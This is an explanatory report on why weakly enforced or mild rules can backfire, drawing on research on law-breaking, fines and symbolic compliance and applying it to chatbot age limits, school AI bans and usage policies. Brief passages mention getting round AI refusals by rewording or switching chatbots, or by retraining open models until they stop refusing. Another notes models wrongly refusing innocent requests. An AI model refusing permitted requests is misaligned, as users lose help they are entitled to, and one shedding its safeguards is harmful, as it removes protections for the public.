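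The published version of Acemoglu and Jackson's paper (2017) has a model of how such silence spreads. Each person decides how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as evading tax or selling shoddy goods, and then deals with a partner picked at random. The law sets a maximum. Law-abiding people report a partner who exceeds it, because the authorities will then force the partner to stop, which reduces the harm and makes the two easier to match. Law-breakers don't report anyone, since an investigation would expose them too. A law-breaker's chance of a fine is therefore

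q + (1 − q) × s

where q is the chance that officials detect the offence unaided and s is the share of people who obey the law. If q is 2 per cent and 90 per cent of people obey, the chance is about 90 per cent. If only 20 per cent obey, it drops to about 22 per cent, although the police are doing exactly the same work. A fine of 1,000 euros then has an expected cost of 216 euros instead of 902, so more people break the law, and fewer are left to report them.

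This norm effect works through fear of punishment, because the expected sanction depends on how many other people obey. Law-breaking can therefore spread even if nobody approves of it. The assumption that officials rely on tips is realistic for some offences. In a 2014 survey of workplace fraud that Acemoglu and Jackson cite, tips revealed 42 per cent of cases, while law enforcement agencies discovered only 2 per cent.

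The model also implies that a strict law can fail when introduced suddenly but succeed in stages. Suppose builders cut corners on a scale from 0 to 1, everyone is now at 0.5, and working with a partner of a different standard costs each of them the square of the gap. The government caps corner-cutting at 0.1 for new builders. One who obeys while working with older partners at 0.5 bears a cost of

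(0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16

If the expected fine from official inspections is only 0.01, builders lose much less by ignoring the law than by obeying it. The older builders are exempt and could safely report newcomers, but they stay silent because reporting would leave them with partners whose standards clash with their own.

If the government instead lowers the cap to 0.45, obeying costs only 0.05² = 0.0025, which is less than the expected fine, so new builders comply. The next generation works with partners at 0.45 and can accept a cap of 0.40. After eight such steps the cap is 0.1, and nobody has broken the law. Acemoglu and Jackson prove a general version of this result for people who care a great deal about matching their partners, provided there is at least a small chance of official detection. Without inspections, obeying even the first small cut in the example would cost builders more than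 ignoring it.

A law that turns many people into offenders can also weaken other laws, because someone who has broken one law avoids drawing attention to breaches of another. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest that harsh laws on minor drug offences may protect gangs and thieves by making much of a neighbourhood unwilling to talk to the police. A second law about as strict as the first has the opposite effect, since it gives people an extra reason to obey both. A school that bans every use of chatbots risks discouraging students from reporting each other. A student who used one to check spelling has broken the rule, and so has a reason to keep quiet about a classmate who handed in a generated essay.

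The model's result reverses if an offence harms the partner badly enough. A stricter law then makes more people obey, because they want to be able to report. The authorities can also counter the effect by offering amnesty or payment to offenders who come forward. The US tax authority pays informants up to 30 per cent of the money it recovers, and one former banker received 104 million dollars. Strict laws can also succeed despite clashing with local norms. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of federal civil rights laws, which transformed behaviour in the American South within a few decades, though the government enforced those laws.

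Duelling is a better example of witnesses keeping quiet than it is evidence for Acemoglu and Jackson's model. Officers kept duelling despite the ban, but the figures don't show that the ban made them duel more. Duellists also fought other duellists, whereas the model assumes that people meet partners at random. Witnesses may have kept quiet because they admired duelling, not because they had something to hide. Acemoglu and Jackson also point to Greece, where people evaded 30 per cent of taxes in 2011, compared with 7 per cent in Britain. This fits the model, but Greece also has a much larger cash economy, which makes evasion easier.

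### When honest people lose out

A broken rule can hurt the people who obey it, even if it doesn't spread law-breaking. *When No Law is Better than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by breaking a rule but everyone does better if all obey. The illustrative numbers below show what one of two people receives.

| | The other obeys | The other breaks the rule |
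|---|---|---|
| You obey | 3 | 0 |
| You break the rule | 4 | 1 |

Without a rule, both people do what the rule would forbid and get 1 each. If officials enforce the rule, both obey and get 3 each. If the rule exists but nobody enforces it, and one person obeys anyway out of conscience or caution, that person gets 0 instead of 1, while the other gets 4. Their combined total is then 4, compared with 2 without a rule, though with other numbers it could be lower than without a rule. The argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that an unenforced rule is unfair to honest people than to the claim that it harms society.

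Bhattacharya and Daouk apply this to insider trading, which means buying or selling shares using confidential information about a company. If no law forbids it, all insiders trade, and competition keeps each one's profit too small to justify seeking better information. If a law forbids it but isn't enforced, the scrupulous insiders stop. The rest face less competition, so becoming better informed is now profitable for them, and ordinary investors lose more to them than they would with no law. Investors who expect this demand a higher return for buying shares, which makes it more expensive for companies to raise money.

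To test the prediction, Bhattacharya and Daouk used monthly stock market returns from 55 countries between 1969 and 1998. They removed the part of each return that risk could explain and treated the rest as a measure of the return investors demand, known as the cost of equity. They counted a law as enforced from the first prosecution under it. About 80 per cent of emerging markets had such a law by the end of 1998, but 70 per cent of those markets had never prosecuted anyone under it. The table shows the estimated change in the cost of equity compared with having no law, in percentage points per month.

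| | Law without a prosecution | Law after a first prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | About 0 | −0.8 |
| Emerging markets | +2.7 | −1.6 |

The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. An extra 2.7 percentage points a month compounds to more than 37 per cent a year, which hardly any company could afford for long. A simpler version of the analysis puts the increase at about 1 point a month, which is still large. The estimates may be too high partly because Bhattacharya and Daouk measured the returns investors received, not those they demanded. If share prices in a country happened to rise sharply after it passed a law, this method would count the rise as an increase in the cost of equity. They did control for the opening of markets to foreigners and for worldwide differences between years.

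Other checks gave mixed support. Trading also became thinner under unenforced laws, in rich and poor countries alike. The rise in the cost of equity was concentrated in countries with more corruption or tighter controls on foreign capital, as the theory predicts if those countries have fewer law-abiding traders. But three other measures, including trust between people, showed no such pattern. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* found that stricter laws generally went with more accurate share prices and more active trading. This finding doesn't rule out harm from unenforced laws, but it is a reason not to conclude that countries should do without them.

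Bhattacharya and Daouk limit their argument to acts that harm others but protect the person who does them. Their example is guns in a lawless town, where anyone who disarms alone is in more danger. Pollution doesn't qualify, because a factory gains no protection from its neighbours' smoke by producing its own.

When a teacher grades on a curve, nobody gains an advantage if everyone uses a chatbot to write essays. But if the teacher bans chatbots and only half the class obeys, the honest half gets lower marks than it would have without the ban. Some of those students may then stop obeying, and if compliance falls below a tipping point, others will follow. Breaking a rule can also cause resentment among people who would not have minded the act itself. For example, non-smokers left a German bistro early when others ignored its smoking ban.

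### When a small fine looks like a price

A rule can also backfire when officials enforce it perfectly but the penalty is small. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with any child not collected by 4 p.m. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under 3 dollars) for parents more than 10 minutes late. The centres added the fine to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels and abolished it 12 weeks later. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the study's weekly records.

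| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine ended (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness more than doubled after the fine began, and it didn't fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Many people favour this explanation and take the result as proof that money drives out morality. The other explanation has nothing to do with norms. The contract had not said what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the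 worst outcome was paying 10 shekels.

The second explanation accounts more easily for what happened after the fine ended, because parents still knew that the centre was lenient. The norm explanation must also assume that people who have paid for something keep treating it as a commodity even when it is free. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The study is therefore good evidence that a small penalty can increase the behaviour it punishes, but weaker evidence that it does so by destroying a norm.

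The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his complaint that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres with changes Rubinstein had suggested, including permission for him to call the managers. Lateness again rose after the fine was introduced, and this time it rose further when the fine ended. Families who had often been late before the fine accounted for more of the increase. The second result makes it less likely that the first was an accident, though the same researchers ran both studies with the same fine.

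The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result with a different kind of fine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the town began to charge late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by the cost. The fine rose with the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort.

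Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but the town introduced them together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The threat of exclusion alone could explain the fall, since parents no longer had reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen. Late pick-ups were also rarer in Asnières before the fine, at about 0.6 per cent, compared with nearly 5 per cent at the six Haifa centres.

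Announcing a mild penalty for breaking a weakly enforced rule is risky when people had imagined a harsh one. A university that has never explained what happens to students caught submitting a chatbot's essay may benefit from their uncertainty. If it announces a five-mark penalty for a first offence, a student who expects to gain ten marks by cheating may decide to do it.

### Compliance for show

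Organisations, unlike most individuals, can also set up a department or write a policy that looks like compliance. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do. In a 1992 article based on a survey of 346 organisations, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible symbols of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which did not necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. As more employers adopted these symbols, people came to regard having them as what a law-abiding employer does.

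Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and reported in 2011 that judges had become more likely to treat companies' symbolic policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. If so, the norm shifted towards having a policy rather than treating people fairly. Employees who complain may also get less support from colleagues who see that the company already has a procedure.

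Such structures sometimes work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and found in 2006 that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and black people in management, whereas giving particular people or committees responsibility for results did more. Asking staff to tick a box each year to confirm that they have read the company's AI policy is closer to the training, while making a named manager answer for how staff use AI is closer to assigning responsibility. Edelman's evidence concerns how far employers fell short of the law's aims, and it doesn't imply that black workers would have been better off without the Civil Rights Act.

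### Do soft rules delay binding ones?

Critics of voluntary codes also argue that the codes reduce pressure for a law by appearing to solve the problem. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this claim in experiments on voluntary environmental programmes, published in 2019. Fairly modest promises by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation, especially when every firm in the industry had joined. This is direct evidence for the critics' claim, but the participants were responding to descriptions of programmes and might not have stayed satisfied if the companies had broken their word.

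Companies often ignore codes of good corporate governance. Bhattacharya and Daouk cite a 2002 press report that 39 such codes were operating in Europe, 25 of them introduced in the previous five years, and that most firms did not comply. With so many codes, a country could look well regulated while little changed inside its companies.

But governments have sometimes turned soft rules into binding ones. In 1989 two United Nations agencies began a voluntary procedure that let countries refuse imports of certain dangerous chemicals. Governments adopted it as a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998, and it became binding in 2004. Asnières sent letters reminding late parents of their duty before it introduced fines. Illinois gave its police stronger powers to enforce its seat-belt law 18 years after passing it.

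These cases show that a strong rule can follow a weak one, but not that the weak rule helped, because nobody knows whether a binding rule would have come sooner without it. Illinois might have passed a stronger seat belt law in 1985, or none at all. Looking backwards from today's laws also makes it easy to find weak rules that later became binding, while leaving out all those that never did. A weak rule's failure can itself prompt a law if people notice it. For example, a broken promise by an AI developer gives legislators something specific to forbid, but only if outsiders can tell that the company broke it.

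### When no rule would be better

Showing that a rule failed is much easier than showing that people would have been better off without it, which requires a comparison with somewhere that had no rule. The insider-trading and day-care studies include such a comparison, but the accounts of duelling and symbolic compliance do not, so those accounts are stronger evidence that the rules were weak than that the rules did harm.

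An unenforced rule is most likely to do harm when people break it to protect themselves, because those who obey it give up their only protection. A chatbot ban has this problem in a class graded on a curve, but mostly not in one graded against a fixed standard. The risk also grows with the share of people who break the rule, since they can no longer report worse behaviour without exposing themselves. Narrowing the rule to what most people already accept, or promising not to punish those who come forward, reduces that risk with few drawbacks.

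A penalty creates a further risk when it is small, certain and clearly the worst that can happen, and people had expected something worse. If they had expected no penalty, even a small fine gives them more to lose. A soft rule can also be worse than none if it takes the place of a binding rule that would probably have passed. The critics' charge has little force where no such rule was likely.

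## Age limits and school bans on AI chatbots

Age limits on chatbots mostly regulate companies and schools, and a child who gets around one rarely loses more than an account. A limit could still reduce use by making chatbots harder to reach, or by changing what families and classmates accept. It is hard to know which happens, because children often use chatbots alone and nobody appears to have published a study of their use before and after a limit took effect.

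### Who must act, and what happens on a breach

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) notes that ChatGPT's minimum age is 13 and that users under 18 need a parent's consent. Since August 2026, OpenAI has put users into a stricter version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software judges them to be under 18, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI designed this version to avoid romantic language and to steer students who want a finished answer towards working it out themselves. The software estimates age from signals such as the times of day someone is active and how long the account has existed. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI applies the restrictions, and an adult can lift them by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

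Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, went further. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers can still make videos and stories there, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

California regulates companion chatbots but allows minors to use them. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires chatbots to remind children every three hours that they are talking to AI, and lets people sue if they can show that a violation injured them (TechInformed, *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*). Some of the duties apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom*, 2025). On its own, the law therefore gives companies a reason not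 to find out whether users are minors.

Lawmakers continue to propose and pass new rules. Another California bill on companion chatbots and children, SB 1119, passed the state Assembly on 31 August 2026 and returned to the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). On 10 September the governor signed laws on children's internet use, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. In Congress, the CHATBOT Act, which senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April, would let parents set time limits and switch off notifications.

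Europe's better-known age limits apply to services other than AI chatbots. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) lists a Greek ban on social media for under-15s and similar plans in France, Portugal, Austria and Denmark, while Britain and Germany require age checks for pornography.

The two largest American school districts announced bans in the same week of September 2026. New York City barred student-facing generative AI software through 8th grade for one school year. The rule covers nearly 600,000 children, and the city also bans companion chatbots in every grade, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools may use a few approved tools, and New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. Los Angeles blocked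 generative AI on the laptops and tablets it issues to about 378,000 students, as Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Previously, students there aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship.

| Rule | Who must act | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's teen version | OpenAI | A teenager posing as an adult moves to the teen version, if the software notices |
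| Anthropic's minimum age of 18 | Anthropic | The company disables the account |
| Character.AI's limit | Character.AI | The teenager loses open-ended chat, if the company notices |
| California's SB 243 | The chatbot company | An injured user may sue the company |
| New York's school ban | Schools, which choose the software | The notice to families mentions no penalty for students |
| Los Angeles's school ban | The district, through a web filter | Nothing prevents students from using AI on their own devices |

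### How many children use chatbots

Most American children have used a chatbot, including many below ChatGPT's minimum age. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and found that 58 per cent of those aged 9 to 12 had used one, rising to 71 per cent at 13 to 15 and 77 per cent at 16 and 17. Some of the youngest may have used a different chatbot or had a parent with them, but children named ChatGPT most often as their favourite AI tool, and anyone can use it without signing up. In Europe, 72 per cent of children aged 9 to 16 had used generative AI in the past month, according to a survey of more than 25,000 that Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026) cite in *Open Problem*.

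Children use AI mainly for fun and homework. Among those in the American survey who used any kind of AI, 89 per cent had used it for entertainment, 85 per cent for schoolwork, 57 per cent for advice about their health or body, and 37 per cent to discuss feelings or personal problems.

Estimates of emotional use vary a good deal. The 37 per cent is a share of AI users, so it comes to about 32 per cent of all children aged 9 to 17. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 12 per cent of teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. A teenager who asks how to word an apology to a friend might say yes to the first question and no to Pew's. The difference matters for estimating how many children limits on companion chatbots could affect.

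### How to find out whether a limit works

Hallitschke and colleagues list as an open question whether age restrictions and checks keep children off AI services. The evidence so far is anecdotal. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the age rules as weakly enforced and easy to avoid with a false age, and reports that young people still get in. These findings may partly reflect the service before it added newer age checks.

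Candidates for Chicago's school board are signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium on generative AI in schools, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Researchers could separate the effect of any ban there from the general growth in AI use by surveying students before it starts and again a few months later, both in Chicago and in nearby districts whose rules stayed the same. If New York's moratorium ends after a year, they could make the same comparison there before and after it lifts.

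The survey would have to be large. Suppose 60 per cent of students use chatbots each week and a ban lowers this to 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, researchers would need about 3,000 students from each area in each round, if they questioned different students each time. They would need even more because classmates tend to behave alike.

A student survey should ask about all chatbots, at home as well as at school, since a student who loses access to one may switch to another. To identify a norm effect, it should ask what share of classmates the student thinks use chatbots, whether those classmates would disapprove of the student using one, what punishment the student expects and how hard a chatbot is to reach. Los Angeles can log app use on its devices to the second, and those logs could be used to check students' answers, but only about use on those devices.

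### Penalties and access

Children risk little by breaking most of these rules, so fear of punishment can't explain much of their compliance. Losing an account with months of conversations would hurt, but OpenAI lets teenagers keep their accounts.

A limit's effect on access depends on what the child wants from a chatbot. Almost any chatbot can help with homework, so a strict one may send students elsewhere. Estonia gave its upper secondary students a learning app in January 2026. Hallitschke and colleagues report that students complained it asked too many questions and kept using other chatbots more often than the app. ChatGPT's teen version could also lose students to other chatbots if it always guides them through every problem.

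A companion chatbot is harder to replace, because a new service has none of the shared history. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses users' accounts of these chatbots. Some users describe age restrictions as taking away something that had helped them cope, and they wanted time to adjust and alternatives. This suggests that the restrictions did block some teenagers, though it doesn't show how many.

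### Parents who want a ban and buy the subscription

A limit may also persuade families that chatbots are dangerous. Bursztyn and colleagues tested the effect of such a warning in an experiment with 993 American parents of teenagers. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, normally 60 dollars, for their teenager's education. The researchers then drew a cash bonus at random. Parents whose figure was higher than the bonus got the subscription and the rest got the cash, so nobody gained by exaggerating.

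All the parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. About half also read that high school students with unrestricted access to AI scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a later test without it. This warning made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills. Of those who read it, 57 per cent preferred a world where no students could use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the others, but the warning made almost no difference to what parents would pay.

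Other families' behaviour affected parents' answers. Each parent named a price for four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price rose by 1.83 dollars for every 10 percentage points, making it more than 60 per cent higher at 80 per cent use than at 20 per cent. In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI didn't make parents rate it more highly or support a ban less. The researchers conclude that parents were responding to pressure to keep up.

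Each parent saw all four situations, so some may have thought they were supposed to give different answers. The study also measured what parents would pay for a better chatbot, but most teenagers can use a free one. The study is still good evidence that a limit which only informs parents about risk would increase support for limits more than it would increase compliance, at least for homework.

### What private use implies for norms

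Nobody has tested how age limits on chatbots affect norms, so the following predictions are inferences from the models and from evidence on other rules.

Giving up a chatbot doesn't cut a teenager off from friends, as leaving Instagram can. Someone who chats with an invented character for fun may therefore be willing to stop even if nobody else does. In the threshold model, that person would have a threshold near zero. If most users were like this, an age limit would have no tipping point. Early compliance wouldn't lead more people to comply, but it also wouldn't collapse, as it might under Australia's social media ban.

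Homework is different, because students compete for marks and places. In the parents' experiment, a fall in other teenagers' use from 80 to 60 per cent would lower the average price by about 3.70 dollars, or roughly an eighth. A ban that worked could therefore reduce demand a little further by easing the pressure to keep up. But parents would have to notice that other teenagers had stopped, and nobody else can tell when a student writes an essay at home without a chatbot. In the Pew survey, 59 per cent of teenagers thought that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, and compliance that others don't see will do little to change that belief.

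Secrecy also has an advantage, because a breach that nobody else sees can't encourage others to break the rule. This applies less to companion chatbots, since young users share their characters and funny conversations on TikTok.

Secrecy should also make esteem matter less than it does for smoking in a bar, because even parents miss much of their teenagers' chatbot use. In the Pew survey, about half of parents said that their teenager used chatbots, while 64 per cent of teenagers said they did. At least a fifth of the teenagers who used chatbots therefore had a parent who didn't report it. Disapproval is probably milder too, because chatbots have obvious benefits, such as explaining algebra.

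How much bystanders notice depends on where a child uses AI. Maheux, who studies adolescents and AI, told Axios (*AI moves into family life*, 2026) that a device in the kitchen is different from a chatbot in a child's bedroom. Children also seldom tell an adult when something goes wrong. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17 per cent of chatbot users had seen something they felt was wrong or unsuitable for their age, and only a third of them had told a trusted adult.

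Parents are still the most likely people to enforce a limit at home. Dutch parents adjusted their rules on alcohol when the legal age changed, and a clear age limit for chatbots might help parents set rules in the same way. Companies can make enforcement easier by giving parents reports on a child's activity, as Character.AI does. But if the child then stops using the chatbot, fear of losing the phone may be as good an explanation as shame.

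### One rule for the whole classroom

A norm against using chatbots is more likely to take hold in the classroom than at home, because a teacher can see at least some of what students do and everyone in class is under the same rule. A student who opens a chatbot during a writing exercise risks a remark from the teacher, and classmates who are struggling to write without one have a reason to resent it.

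The new bans leave little room for norms to affect students' AI use during lessons. New York's rule applies to schools, which may not use the software, and in Los Angeles a filter blocks it. If students use less AI on school devices, reduced access is enough to explain it. An effect of norms would be easier to detect at home, where neither measure applies, although students might also use less AI there because teachers had changed the homework.

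Students also have to know about a ban for it to set a norm, although a filter works on students who have never heard of it. The Los Angeles ban surprised school board members and parents at the meeting where officials announced it, and one member, Nick Melvoin, told staff that it did not seem well publicised.

Even well-informed students may struggle to tell what counts as a breach. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, says that generative AI is hard to separate from other software. It is now in some predictive text, translation tools and slide designers. Google puts an AI summary above its search results, and Los Angeles has told students not to interact with it. But students can hardly avoid reading the summary, and a classmate who objected would look foolish. Classmates are more likely to disapprove when someone breaks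 a narrower rule, such as one against handing in text that a chatbot wrote.

Schools could ease the pressure to keep up because they can set rules for a whole class at once, which is why Bursztyn and colleagues suggest collective action by schools. But if a ban applies only at school and homework still counts towards the grade, students who use a chatbot at home keep their advantage. Having students write graded essays in class would remove that advantage, even if nobody's opinion of chatbots changed.

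### A clear line, at a price

Supporters think that children need a clear rule even if some break it. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in the city, told Klein that it is a "lazy argument" to say nobody should try to ban AI because it is everywhere. Clancy also expects restrictions to push companies to remove the worst features, which could protect even children who break the rules.

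Critics answer that children lose something useful, and the evidence on learning gives both sides some support. Hallitschke and colleagues describe a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 per cent lower in an exam than those who had practised without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of full solutions did about as well as those without AI. The trial justifies keeping ordinary chatbots out of maths practice, but it suggests that a better-designed tool can avoid the harm. It provides little evidence about younger children, the main target of New York's ban.

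The privacy objection is that a service can't identify children without checking adults too. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that checking every user's age inconveniences adults and forces chatbots to collect more personal information. Some young users of companion chatbots also raised privacy concerns.

When companies estimate age from behaviour, fewer adults have to prove their age, but some still do. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors. If the software misses 12 of them, in line with the error rate reported for OpenAI's system, it finds 88. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 900 adults (an invented figure), that adds 45 people. About a third of those flagged would then be adults, who would have to send a selfie or use the teenage version of the chatbot. The company could flag fewer adults by requiring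 stronger evidence, but it would then miss more minors.

Ambrose would rather have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and require apps with age-restricted content to check for the mark. Adults would not have to take a selfie to prove their age, and access would be harder for children whose parents use the setting. It would not restrict children whose parents never turn it on, or who borrow an unmarked phone. Unsure parents would probably be more likely to use the setting if other parents did, so the proposal may depend on norms among parents more than the age checks it would replace do.

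## Usage policies for people who use AI

Adults mostly encounter AI rules in the usage policies of AI providers, employers and journals. These organisations can rarely see what someone types into a chatbot or where the answer ends up. A policy can work through norms only if users know about it, believe other people accept it, and expect to lose something by ignoring it, even if it is just a colleague's respect.

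### Few users read the terms

Providers' policies usually go unread. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, and reported in 2014 that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Most of those read only a small part of it. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for an invented social network whose terms asked for their first-born child as payment. They spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would take at least 15 minutes to read, and 98 per cent missed the clause.

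Both studies predate ChatGPT, but there is little reason to think people read a chatbot's terms more carefully. A student who knows that OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty probably heard it from a teacher, and in that case the teacher's rule is the one that matters.

Few users read a provider's policy, and those who do can learn little from it about what other users accept. They also risk little by ignoring it, because if they lose an account, they can usually open one with another company in minutes.

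### What the software refuses

Providers also train their models to refuse some of the requests that their policies forbid. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and the chatbot declines. The user can reword the question, try another chatbot or look for a video. The refusal delays the user's access to the instructions by a few minutes, but it may not change what the user thinks of burglary or what they believe the neighbours think of it.

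Users can also learn from a refusal, as when a chatbot explains why mixing two cleaning products is dangerous. But models sometimes refuse people with innocent requests, such as someone locked out of their own shed, and a user who has seen this may blame a refusal on a clumsy filter rather than conclude that the request was wrong.

A provider could separate the effect of the filter from that of the written policy by loosening the filter and leaving the policy unchanged. If misuse stayed as rare as before, the policy or existing norms would be part of the reason. If misuse rose, the filter had been preventing at least some of it.

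### Licences that nobody can police

Anyone can download an openly released model, run it on their own computer and train it further until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot filter requests or close accounts, and it has no record of how people use the model. Its only remaining control is the licence, which may forbid certain uses.

Meta could not fully enforce the ban on military uses in its acceptable use policy for Llama models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on one of the models. Meta called this unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

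The same licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Only a handful of companies are that large, so Meta can identify them all, and one that complies may simply fear a lawsuit. A hobbyist who follows the licence alone at home has no such fear and is not being watched, so conscience or respect for the licence better explains their behaviour than pressure from others. Norms are more likely to take hold on public sites where developers share modified models, because other developers can see the uploads and object.

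### Posting a rule where people act

People are much more likely to notice a rule at the moment it applies. J. Nathan Matias (2019) tested this in a Reddit science forum with 13 million subscribers. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions over a month in 2016 and displayed the forum's rules at the top of a randomly chosen subset. In those discussions, newcomers' compliance was more than 8 percentage points higher, and their participation was 70 per cent higher on average.

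This is good evidence that displaying a rule changes conduct, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message warned that abusive comments, off-topic comments and jokes would be removed, and mentioned 1,200 moderators who "encourage respectful discussion". Newcomers may have changed their behavior because they learned what the community expects, or because they expected moderators to delete comments that broke the rules.

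The rise in participation complicates the result further. Different people may have joined once they expected less abuse, so compliance could improve even if nobody changed their behaviour. More newcomers also give moderators more comments to check. Suppose that 100 newcomers would arrive without the message and 30 of them would break a rule. If 170 arrive with the message and 22 per cent of them break one, the moderators have about 37 offenders to deal with instead of 30.

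Promises to be honest can also work. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people play a tax game for money, some of them after taking one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The players were anonymous to one another, so the effect probably owes more to conscience than to reputation. The wording mattered, and the experts who had chosen the oaths could not predict which would work best. A university that asks students to sign a statement about AI use should therefore test the wording before relying on it.

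Few randomised studies have tested AI-use statements themselves. A teacher could easily run one by showing a one-line rule above the upload button to a randomly chosen half of a large class. Measuring chatbot use would be harder, because students who have just promised not to use a chatbot have more reason to lie about it.

### Workplace bans and reported use

Employers can tell staff directly about rules on AI use, but many have not set any. In a 2025 study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, about two in five employees reported that their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Almost half of those using AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, and 57 per cent had hidden their use or presented AI-generated work as their own.

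In a 2023 survey of more than 14,000 workers by the software company Salesforce, 40 per cent of those who used generative AI at work had used a banned tool. This figure leaves out everyone who obeyed a ban by not using AI at all, so it can make bans look less effective than they are. Suppose that 1,000 employees want to use a forbidden chatbot and the ban stops 900 of them. If a survey of AI users then reaches only the other 100, all of them will report using a banned tool.

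Encouragement from employers seems to make workers much more likely to use AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and found that 83 per cent had used chatbots for work where employers encouraged it, compared with 47 per cent elsewhere. Encouragement shows staff that nobody will think less of them for using AI. But employers who encourage it often also pay for the chatbot and train people to use it, so easier access could explain much of the gap. Since nearly half of workers without encouragement had used chatbots anyway, many staff don't seem to wait for approval.

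### Journals that ask for disclosure

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that 70 per cent had adopted AI policies, which mainly required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew about as much in journals with a policy as in those without. That alone is not a major failure, because most of the policies allow authors to use AI as long as they disclose it.

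The disclosure figures are more damaging. He and Bu searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1 per cent) disclosed AI use. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), only about one in 40 papers suspected of containing AI writing disclosed it.

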